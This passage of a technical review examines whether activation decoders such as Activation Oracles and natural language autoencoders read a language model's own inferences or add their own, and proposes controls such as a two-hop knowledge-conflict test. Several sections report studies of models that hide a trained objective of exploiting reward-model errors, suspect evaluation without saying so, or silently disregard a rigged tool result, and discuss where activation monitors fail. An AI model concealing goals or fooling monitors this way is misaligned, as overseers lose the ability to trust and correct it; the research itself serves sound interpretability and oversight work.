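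They argue that an adapter this simple has little capacity to learn spurious patterns. It can't store the fact that Plato wrote *The Republic*, for instance. But the decoder behind it is a complete copy of Llama, which has learned that fact and can use all 32 layers to retrieve it. In another example, the inspected model was given the text "propagating gradients back through a neural network", and four of the five descriptions mentioned backpropagation, the standard name for this procedure. The decoder could have recovered the phrase and supplied the name itself.

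The word order also limits what the bridge result can show. In the prompt about *The Republic*, "was born in the city of" comes after the title, so the model has not yet processed the birthplace question when it reaches "Republic". Finding Plato there therefore reflects how it processes "the author of the novel The Republic", or only the title. The comparisons with untrained decoding and probes don't separate these possibilities, but changing the relation, as Yang and colleagues did, would help do so.

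## Descriptions produced without a question

A question gives a decoder part of what it needs to work out an answer. The prompt "The current CEO of" supplies a relation, and "Does the model think it is being tested?" suggests a reply. The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder receives no question, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second model, the reconstructor, can rebuild the activation. Both features might make the verbalizer less likely to add inferences that the inspected model never made.

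### One activation and no cue

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss how to find out whether a model suspects that it is being tested. The simplest way would be to show the model its transcript afterwards and ask, but the model would then reread the whole transcript and might combine clues that it had not combined while writing. The verbalizer receives only one activation, and they "speculate that it is structurally less able to make additional inferences". They report no experiment that tests this.

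The argument is plausible for conclusions that depend on clues scattered over a long transcript. It is weaker for two-hop questions, because a single activation can easily hold Microsoft and the relation "current CEO of", which is all the decoder needs. The verbalizer also has plenty of computation. In a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, the activation comes from layer 20 and passes through all 28 layers of the verbalizer. Anthropic's verbalizers write about 500 tokens per activation, which leaves room for intermediate results.

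The warm start may even teach the verbalizer to add inferences. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries used for it, describing what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where a text stopped. One passage breaks off after "Annals of the Jos", and Claude's summary states that the name of the Joseon dynasty must come next. The verbalizer then learned to produce this summary from the activation. The inspected model had probably made the same prediction, but the training example would have been identical if it had not.

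The second argument is that a decoder that isn't asked a question can't use the question as a cue to guess the answer. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers later found faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with replies in the original language.

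If the researchers had asked an Activation Oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, the oracle could have guessed yes. They had also fine-tuned verbalizers to answer questions, and one of these oracles, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, invented a motive involving a memorable brand name. They found such inventions harder to recognise than those in descriptions produced without a question, because the question gives the oracle something to build a story around. Simple rewordings of a question also raised or lowered the scores by about 10%.

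This is a good reason to give unprompted descriptions more weight, but leaving out the question removes only the researcher's cue. An activation from "the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic" can itself cue a name, and a verbalizer can respond to that cue much as the inspected model would. A description that mentions Nadella could therefore reflect an inference by either model. It would be better evidence of an inference by the inspected model if the source text had not cued a chief executive's name, although attribute enrichment could then explain the name.

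### The tool that returned 492

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer could infer more than the activation encodes and describe structure that isn't there. They recommend using descriptions to form hypotheses and checking these with other methods.

In one case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had calculated 491 in advance and went back to this stored answer instead of using the tool's result.

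The reply shows that the model calculated 491 at some point, since the tool had given it a different number. The descriptions also suggest when the model did so, but on their own they are weak evidence of the timing. The verbalizer began as a copy of a model that can evidently solve the problem without a tool, so if an activation retained the problem, the verbalizer could have calculated 491 itself.

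The researchers checked the claim with *attribution graphs*. A sparse autoencoder first breaks an activation down into a small number of active directions, called features, that people can often label. Gradients are then used to estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both contributed to the final answer, but the features for 91 contributed more.

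The conclusion rests mainly on the graphs because they involve no second language model that could do the arithmetic. A sparse autoencoder computes each feature with one linear step and a threshold, so it could hardly derive the last two digits from separately stored numbers. The graphs also connect the early result to the model's answer, whereas a description covers only one activation. However, people assign the feature labels, the label "ends in 91" identifies only the last two digits of 491, and a gradient only estimates the effect of changing the feature.

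The graphs also corrected the descriptions in one respect by showing that the model used the tool's result as well as its own. They do not support the descriptions' mention of deception at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret that mention as the model noticing the discrepancy, because earlier tokens showed no sign of a plan to deceive.

The researchers used a different check on a poem. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, although the prompt did not. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at the line break. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

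The model can therefore use what the reconstructor produces. This is weaker evidence that "rabbit" was in the original activation, because a strong push towards "mouse" might have changed the rhyme even if the model had not yet chosen one.

### Identifying an activation and describing it truly

In principle, the reconstruction loss discourages unsupported claims, because a claim that doesn't match the activation should make the activation harder to rebuild. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Opus 4.6, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract claims about the input text from the descriptions and judge whether they were true. Haiku judged about 64% of the claims about themes to be true, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details.

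The researchers then deleted one claim at a time. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim did more harm if the claim was related to the text. The differences were too noisy for the reconstructor to be a good test of whether an individual claim is true. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, although the researchers note that one might have expected it to fall.

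*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that these results reflect closeness to the text rather than truth. A false claim about a related subject still points the reconstructor to roughly the right activation, and true claims help most because they are usually the closest to the text. Every claim in the test was also about the input text, so the test provides no evidence about claims about the model's reasoning.

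Their main argument is that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. They illustrate this with earlier work at Anthropic, in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 a two-hop question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. To test whether the model was using Texas to reach its answer, the researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and activated one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

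Suppose one description of the Texas activation is "the state where Dallas is" and another is "the Lone Star State". Both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model arrived at it. If a reconstructor could recover Texas from either, the two descriptions would receive the same score. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the example is idealised, since a real activation contains much more than Texas and the two phrases would not produce identical reconstructions.

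The same problem affects the Visual Basic question. "The model has worked out that the company is Microsoft" and "the text concerns Microsoft" are different claims about the model, but they could produce similar reconstructions. If they did, a low reconstruction error would be poor evidence that the model had worked out which company it was.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap between identifying an activation and telling true descriptions of it from false ones. The experiment used one released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, with its reconstructor as the judge. A candidate description $c$ of an activation $h$ received the score

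$$\cos(\mathrm{AR}(c), h)$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(c)$ is the activation that the reconstructor produces from $c$. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is higher when they point in more similar directions.

Denamganaï first took 40 activations from different conversations and compared each one's description with eight descriptions of other activations. The correct description won all 320 comparisons. Another language model then changed one claim in each description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of comparisons with these altered versions, averaged over 35 conversations. The 95% confidence interval, 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

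The small size of the edits explains much of this. The reconstruction already missed the true activation by about 22 degrees, and changing one claim hardly affected the error:

| Change to the description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, all claims kept | 1.78° |
| Description of a different activation | 23.86° |

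Rewording a description without changing its meaning therefore worsened its performance far more than making one claim false. The results still weakly suggested sensitivity to truth, because versions with a false claim did slightly worse than the originals, while mechanical word swaps stayed at chance.

As a judge, the reconstructor had advantages that a human reader lacks, since it had trained with the verbalizer and Denamganaï compared its output with the real activation. But Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. If "trademark" was already wrong, replacing it with "copyright" swapped one false claim for another, and neither description should have won. Specific claims in Anthropic's descriptions are often false, so this may have pulled the result towards 50%. The two descriptions in each pair also differed only in claims about the conversation, and the reconstructor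 might do better or worse on claims about the model's own inferences.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, also changed individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. In descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, changing a claim had a detectable effect for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as accurately as they recovered the general topic. The verbalizer therefore probably added many details that were absent from the activations, although nobody had asked for any.

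### Training that begins with false descriptions

If descriptions had to be true for the activation to be rebuilt from them, training should correct a verbalizer that starts out making false claims. Researchers tested this by training autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. For one autoencoder, they asked Claude to write warm-start descriptions that were related to each passage but entirely false.

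| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 70% | 68% |
| True claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made the false descriptions slightly more accurate and the ordinary ones much less accurate.

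The false descriptions were still somewhat informative. Claude usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly even when it invented everything else, and other tests suggest that the part of a description about the last token matters most for reconstruction. The inventions may also have varied with the passage in ways the reconstructor could learn. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and the ordinary autoencoder in this experiment was much less accurate than the one Anthropic trained for Opus 4.6.

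Training removed content that carried no information. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start description, it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. That sentence took up space and was the same for every activation, whereas an inference made by the verbalizer varies with the premises in the activation. "Nadella" can help identify an activation that contains only Microsoft and the relation "current CEO of", so there is no clear reason for training to remove it.

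### Whether the reconstructor could supply a missing inference

The reconstructor is built from the layers that the inspected model would have used to make any inference contained in the activation, so it may be able to make the same inference from the description.

Suppose the inspected model has retrieved Microsoft, but the description mentions only "the company that created Visual Basic". The reconstructor may retrieve Microsoft from this phrase and include it in the rebuilt activation, making the reconstruction accurate even though the description left out the inference. When a description omits an inference but still yields an accurate reconstruction, the omission is therefore weak evidence that the model did not make the inference.

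In the reverse case, the activation identifies only Visual Basic and the relation, and the verbalizer adds Microsoft. If the reconstructor encoded everything in the description, its activation would represent Microsoft too strongly and the loss would rise. But the verbalizer and reconstructor train together. If the verbalizer regularly names the companies behind products, the reconstructor can learn that such descriptions go with activations that identify only the product, so the verbalizer can add the inference without raising the loss.

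Dingeto found that pairs trained together can develop conventions of this kind. The experiment used texts generated from templates, so Dingeto knew exactly which facts the inspected model had processed before each activation. The verbalizer confidently filled in every fact, including ones the model had not reached yet. In all five ordinary training runs, the pair developed *private codes*, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected the reconstruction, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

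The released autoencoders show less sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. In Denamganaï's experiment, a typical paraphrase by an outside model moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of its distance from the reconstruction of a different activation. But these tests can't detect an inference that the reconstructor has learned to discount, because the inference would survive paraphrase or translation.

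### Suspicions and hidden objectives

Independent checks are hardest to find for the conclusions that safety researchers most want to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspects a test without saying so. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts also counted, and both were about designing evaluations.

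When the researchers rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in every case. The model may have been less suspicious, but decoder composition would produce the same result. If an activation encodes the layout of a benchmark question, the verbalizer can recognise the layout and add that this is an evaluation. A more realistic prompt removes that clue for both models. Šekrst and Geld similarly object that a representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change with the rewriting just as a belief would.

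Steering provides better evidence. A vector was built from the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a similar control prompt. Adding this vector to the model's activations made the descriptions mention testing more often, and subtracting it made them mention testing less often. The descriptions therefore depend on something inside the model, though the vector may represent the topic of testing as well as a belief that the model is being tested.

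Another experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit errors in reward models (which score a model's responses during training) and to hide this. It had learned about these errors from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named the study, even for general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?". An automated investigator with access to these descriptions could find the cause of the behaviour without seeing the training data.

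The verbalizer had started from the altered model, so it had learned about the study too and could have recalled it from its own weights. This matters for the claim that the model was thinking about the study while it wrote something unrelated, such as a recipe, though it may not matter to an investigator who only wants to know what the model has learned. One comparison suggests that the activations contributed. Verbalizers trained on a later layer named individual errors but did not mention reward models, which agrees with earlier work that found no features for reward-model errors in later layers. A verbalizer that recalled the study from its own weights might have mentioned reward models at either layer.

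In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic's interpretability team sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly, because more capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it out.

### Training the inspected model to be readable

Dingeto proposes changing the inspected model rather than the decoder. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear predictors that have to read chosen facts or words from the model's activations while the model trains. The combined objective is

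$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}(h(\theta), y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\phi$ for those of the predictors. The first term is the usual loss for predicting text. The second measures how badly the predictors recover the chosen content $y$ from the activation $h$, and $w$ scales this term. Because $h$ depends on $\theta$, training pushes the model itself to keep the content in a form that a linear reader can use.

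On the synthetic texts, newly trained verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The results were less complete on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. New linear probes detected the chosen words with an AUC of 0.95 or higher, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. A new verbalizer stated the words correctly only 44 to 46% of the time, though the rate was close to zero without RECAP.

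The main benefit is that a probe can check the verbalizer. Dingeto had an adversary edit descriptions to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high. The edits removed about 87% of the penalty for false claims. A probe on the RECAP model still detected them with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

With RECAP, a researcher could choose the bridge entity of a two-hop question as the content to keep readable. A probe could then check whether a description that mentions Microsoft matches the activation. But the training would encourage the model to represent Microsoft at that point, so the result would apply to the retrained model and might not hold for the original. RECAP requires researchers to choose the content in advance, while descriptions without a question are most useful for finding things nobody thought to ask about.

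## Experiments that can tell the two explanations apart

An experiment can distinguish the two explanations only if they predict different replies. For the Visual Basic question they usually don't, because the fact that Satya Nadella runs Microsoft is stored in both the inspected model and the decoder. Each design below changes one part of the experiment, such as the activation, the source prompt or the decoder, and keeps the rest fixed. The designs that are easiest to run can show that a reply depends on the activation, but they can't rule out that the decoder made the inference itself.

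### Removing or replacing the activation

The simplest control is to run the decoder on its usual prompt without inserting an activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends making this a standard check. If the replies stay just as good, as they did for Qwen's censored topics, the decoder didn't need the activation. If accuracy drops, the original answers didn't come from the decoder's prompt and weights alone, but they could still come from decoder composition, which takes its premises from the activation. Without an activation, the decoder has no information that the question concerns Visual Basic, so it would fail under either explanation.

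Inserting an activation from a different question avoids giving a trained decoder an input unlike any in its training. Bauer and colleagues call this a swap test and rewarded oracles for passing it during reinforcement learning. The training also rewarded other qualities, and it raised some benchmark scores and lowered others. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter swap, which keeps the candidate answers fixed and changes only the activation. If the ranking of the candidates changes with the activation, it can't just reflect the reader's general preference for some of them. But an activation that held only Microsoft and the relation "current CEO of" would also move Nadella up the ranking.

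Researchers can also use swaps to measure guessing. They insert activations from one question and count how often the reply happens to match the answer to a different question.

### Comparing the decoder with a reader of the text

A text-only reader, such as the one Li and colleagues used, reads the source prompt itself. If it fails where the decoder succeeds, recovering the text can't fully explain the decoder's success. If it does equally well, the task can't show that the decoder conveys privileged information, but the inspected model may still have made the inference.

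The comparison is fairer if the text-only model has had the same training as the oracle, as in the version Bauer and colleagues tried, because the oracle then has no advantage from practice at answering. However, this text-only model reads all the earlier text and is a copy of the inspected model, so it can compute the same activations itself. Equal scores would therefore not show that the oracle relies on text inversion. Bauer and colleagues think that if the scores were equal on all tasks, oracles would be no better than text readers for monitoring, but researchers could still use oracles to find out what a specific activation contains.

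Denamganaï's general rule is that a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. A reader who knows the facts can tell from the Visual Basic question who the chief executive is, but not whether the inspected model had worked this out by layer 15. The dispute is about what the model had worked out, so a benchmark that gives a point for "Satya Nadella" tests the wrong claim.

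### Removing the second relation from the source prompt

Another control shortens the source prompt to "the company that created Visual Basic" and takes the activation from the same last token. If the decoder names Nadella as often as before, the name can appear without "current CEO of" in the source prompt. Either attribute enrichment or decoder composition would then be enough to explain it.

A drop is harder to interpret, because the inspected model may have stopped retrieving Nadella, or the decoder may have stopped receiving the relation it needed to complete the chain. Putting the relation in the decoder prompt in both conditions reduces this ambiguity, since the prompt then always asks for a chief executive.

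*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a similar control for analogies. The researchers combined the activations of three words and checked whether the description included the fourth. Since the third word alone might suggest the fourth, they also described only the third word's activation, and reported results for the analogies in which this baseline never produced the fourth word. Separately, they compared descriptions that mentioned an input word with descriptions that didn't, to see whether the verbalizer had named an input and then drifted to something associated with it. The same comparison would be useful for two-hop questions. If "Nadella" appeared mainly in replies that had already mentioned Microsoft, the decoder might be using its own text as an intermediate result.

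The filters in *Hopping Too Late* also removed parts of the question, but they checked only the inspected model's most probable answer. A decoder that samples thousands of replies might still name Yoko Ono from the activations of the shortened prompt "The spouse of Imagine is". Running the decoder on the shortened prompts would show how often this happens.

### Identical tokens over different states

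A researcher can also take activations from identical tokens that follow different text, as *Current activation oracles are hard to use* did with complete and incomplete problems. The decoder then can't rely only on which tokens it is reading. Bauer and colleagues include such a task in their benchmark and consider it a relatively clean test. But attention may have carried earlier words to these tokens, and the decoder could recover those words and reason from them.

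Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used both identical tokens and a reader that can't reason. They inserted meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and the place for its answer. Two large open models answered more accurately with the filler, even though they wrote no reasoning. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. It also rose from 61% to 70% on questions about one letter of a name the model must first recall, such as the final letter of Haryana's capital.

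Brauer and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the activations on the filler tokens. For questions that asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, one number was most readable on the early dots and the other on later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered incorrectly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them. A decoder that could add might have reported the correct sum anyway, which would have made the failure look like a successful inference that the model hadn't expressed.

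The study also shows that composition can return when a language model interprets the output of a simple reader. Brauer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each question, but not the question, and asked what the model had been reasoning about. On the two-fact sums, the two most prominent numbers in DeepSeek's list were the right ones in 35.2% of cases, while Claude identified both in 82.3%. To test whether Claude was inferring the numbers, they removed every token that wasn't a number, and its score fell to 36.4%. In another control, they replaced the two correct numbers with random ones and kept the other tokens, and the score fell to 39.2%.

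They conclude that Claude selects from numbers in the list. That probably explains much of its advantage, but the 39.2% needs another explanation, since the correct numbers had been taken out. Claude could have seen "tungsten" in the list and recalled that its atomic number is 74. The systems of equations don't have this problem, because they use nonsense variable names and random numbers. On these, the logit lens alone found the unstated middle value in 82.1% of cases, and adding Claude raised this only to 82.6%. Nobody had fitted the logit lens to the task, so this is good evidence that DeepSeek had computed the value itself.

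### Readers that can't make the hop

A decoder can complete the chain of inference itself only if it has both the relevant facts and enough layers to use them. If a decoder that lacks either still produces the answer, the inspected model probably put the answer in the activations, though attribute enrichment remains possible.

A researcher can measure whether a decoder lacks the ability to make an inference itself. The researcher takes an activation for Microsoft from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Microsoft", inserts it into the decoder with the prompt "The current CEO of", and finds the last insertion layer at which the decoder still names Nadella. Later insertions leave the decoder too few layers to get from Microsoft to Nadella. If it still names Nadella when it receives an activation from the full question at one of those later layers, that hop must have happened before the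 insertion. Enrichment may already have added Nadella to the neutral activation, but this would only make the cut-off later and the test stricter. In the two-hop experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, success was concentrated at insertion layers 6 to 16 of 40, so layers above 16 would be the natural place to try this in Vicuna.

When a weak decoder fails to find an answer, that is much weaker evidence that the answer is absent. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compared decoders that matched the inspected model with a Qwen3-4B decoder that read other models' activations. The matching decoders were almost always better at retrieving facts, especially for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, though the Qwen decoder sometimes did as well on broader information about meaning. The paper attributes the gap in fact retrieval to small errors in aligning the two models' internal coordinates,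 which matter more when the answer is a specific entity. Two-hop questions ask for specific entities, so a decoder from another model family is likely to miss many answers that are present.

### Changing the inspected model's activations

A correct decoding doesn't show that the inspected model uses the decoded content. To test whether it does, a researcher changes that content during the model's own run and watches the output. If a decoder reports Microsoft and the model uses that content, replacing Microsoft with Apple in the activation should change the model's answer from Nadella to Tim Cook. The experiment that used a natural language autoencoder to change a planned rhyme followed this approach.

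Brauer and colleagues copied the keys and values (the vectors that later tokens read through attention) from one question's run into another's, only at the positions of the filler dots. They used 500 pairs of questions that asked for a fact plus a given number. The questions in each pair had the same number but different facts. The transplant moved the donor question's answer from about 96th place to 11th in the receiving run's ranking, and the model gave the donor's answer in 13% of cases. For the systems of equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th place to 15th, but the model gave it in only 6.4% of cases.

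The best evidence comes from the sums of two facts. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the logit lens often found the first number produced 93% of the shift in rank from transplanting the whole filler region. The other 41 positions had little effect, so the answer depended mainly on the positions where the number was readable.

A transplant copies everything at a position, including any premises. If the dots carried the question's wording as well as the retrieved fact, the donor's answer could become more likely because the receiving model did the retrieval itself. Inserting an entity from a neutral sentence, as Shi did, avoids copying the question. Shi also tried the reverse on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, after training them to represent a new bridge entity in a form the second hop can use. Putting the old entity back reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from 51–53% to 12–31%,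 which shows that the later layers depend on which entity is present. But inserting an entity can't confirm that a decoded entity was already there.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers who train probes have a standard method for estimating how much of a score comes from the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The activations contain no information about these labels beyond the word's identity, so the probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

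$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer is slightly more accurate on the real task and much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which the probe can then use as a shortcut.

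Researchers still use the method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising an activation's position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

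Control tasks transfer poorly to generative decoders because they measure what a reader learns from the labels in its own training, and an untrained Patchscope has had no such training. If a researcher assigned a random chief executive to each company, the Patchscope would score near zero on the control and therefore appear almost perfectly selective. But the control can't detect facts the decoder learned in pretraining, such as who runs Microsoft. Fine-tuning the decoder on random labels wouldn't detect them either, because it would measure how much the decoder can memorise during fine-tuning.

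*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest code that transmits the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure accounts for how hard the labels are to learn and avoids tuning the probe for selectivity. A pretrained decoder would still have an unfair advantage, because it needs few or no examples to name the chief executives of well-known companies.

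Selectivity can also make a pretrained reader look worse than it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that prompting a pretrained model was the least selective of the three methods it tested, although its other experiments indicated the opposite. The researchers then repeated the control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy fell substantially for all three methods. A control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the reader, contrary to the assumption behind selectivity.

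### A two-hop knowledge conflict test

A control task uses labels that only the probe can learn. For a pretrained decoder it makes more sense to do the reverse and use facts that only the inspected model has learned. The knowledge conflict tests with PersonaQA did this for single facts about invented people. A two-hop version would give both models the same first fact and different second facts:

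| | Inspected model | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which company created Visual Basic? | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Who is Microsoft's CEO? | Tim Cook (A) | Satya Nadella (B) |

Fine-tuning would teach the inspected model the false fact that Tim Cook is the CEO of Microsoft. The model would then process "the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic", and the decoder would read the activation on the last token. The decoder should name Nadella if it supplies the CEO from its own knowledge, and Cook if it reads the inspected model's conclusion. The fine-tuning texts would never mention Cook together with Visual Basic, so the inspected model could hardly have memorised the answer to the whole question.

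Two findings support putting the conflict in the second fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models fail to combine two facts learned by fine-tuning on synthetic data, but can succeed when one fact is synthetic and the other natural. In Shi's experiments, models given ordinary fine-tuning correctly answered 81–89% of two-hop questions when the new fact came second, but only about 30% when it came first and supplied the bridge entity. A conflict in the first fact would therefore often leave the decoder no inference to read.

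Nobody appears to have published this test on two-hop questions as of early December 2026. In the nearest proposal, Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the two models respond differently and checking whether the decoder changes its response when it receives the inspected model's activations. They add that models with different training cut-off dates would provide such differences without fine-tuning. For a two-hop question, the new response has to be A, because a disturbance could also change the response.

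*MQuAKE* (2023) already provides suitable multi-hop questions, whose answers change when a researcher edits one of the underlying facts. For example, changing the British head of government from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak changes the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?". That edit changes the first fact, but the edited fact came second in 241 of the 300 two-hop cases that Shi used to test Qwen2.5-7B. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) gives an example of the required kind, in which the edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain and the question asks which country the world's tallest building is in.

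### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher tests 200 questions, each with its own A and B, using a decoder prompt that asks for the relevant attribute, such as the company's chief executive. To measure guessing, the researcher inserts activations from the same fine-tuned model on unrelated questions and scores the replies as if they answered the original questions. The researcher also runs each question without its second relation, leaving a source prompt such as "the company that created Visual Basic".

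| Reply | Full question | Unrelated activation | No second relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (inspected model's fact) | 30 | 4 | 18 |
| B (decoder's fact) | 120 | 10 | 124 |
| Other | 50 | 186 | 58 |

The guess rates are 2% for A and 5% for B. Subtracting them leaves 26 A replies and 110 B replies. This subtracts slightly too much if the decoder guesses only when neither model has supplied the fact. In that case, let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of questions on which the reply uses the inspected model's fact and the decoder's fact, and let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the guess rates. The observed shares are

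$$p_A = a + (1-a-b)\,g_A, \qquad p_B = b + (1-a-b)\,g_B$$

With $p_A = 0.15$ and $p_B = 0.60$, the solution is $a \approx 0.145$ and $b \approx 0.587$, or about 29 and 117 questions. The choice of correction makes little difference here.

In an ordinary experiment, both models would hold the same second fact, and A and B would be the same name. The decoder would then answer 150 of the 200 questions correctly (75%). Giving the models conflicting second facts shows that the inspected model supplied the second fact in at most a fifth of these correct answers.

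The control without the second relation reduces the number further. When the source prompt doesn't ask for a chief executive, the decoder still gives 18 A replies, about 14 more than guessing would produce. The extra replies probably come from attribute enrichment. The full question produces 12 more A replies, which are the evidence for an inference that depends on the question. Suppose 16 questions gave A only with the relation and 4 gave A only without it. If the relation made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 1% of the time. So the decoder appears to succeed on 75% of the questions, but there is direct evidence that the inspected model made the two-hop inference for only about 6% of them.

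### Why A and B are not equally informative

The decoder's weights contain B, so apart from lucky guesses it can answer A only because of something in the activation. An answer of A is therefore evidence that the inspected model supplied the second fact. Together with the control for enrichment, it is also evidence that the inspected model made an inference.

A B reply shows that the decoder completed the chain with its own fact, but not that the inspected model failed to complete it. The activation may have contained both Microsoft and Cook, and the decoder may have detected only Microsoft and then produced Nadella. Decoders can miss content that is available to them, as Bersia and Gaintseva found with secret words. The inspected model may also have retrieved Cook in a later layer. The 6% in the example is therefore a lower limit, and the 120 B replies provide no upper limit.

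The inspected model's own answers help to interpret the B replies. If it goes on to answer "Tim Cook" to 90 of those 120 questions, it made the inference at some point in those 90, and the decoder either missed it or read the activation too early. Reading successive layers could distinguish these possibilities. A decoder that can combine the premises itself will name Nadella as soon as they are available and may switch to Cook once the inspected model's answer becomes prominent. The layer where the replies switch from B to A would be a better estimate of when the model makes the inference than the layer where a correct answer first appears.

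Scores for fixed candidates can detect A even when the decoder's reply is B. Let $h_{\text{edited}}$ be the activation from the fine-tuned model and $h_{\text{original}}$ the activation from the original model on the same text. The researcher compares the decoder's probabilities for the two names:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p(A\mid h_{\text{edited}})}{p(B\mid h_{\text{edited}})} - \log\frac{p(A\mid h_{\text{original}})}{p(B\mid h_{\text{original}})}$$

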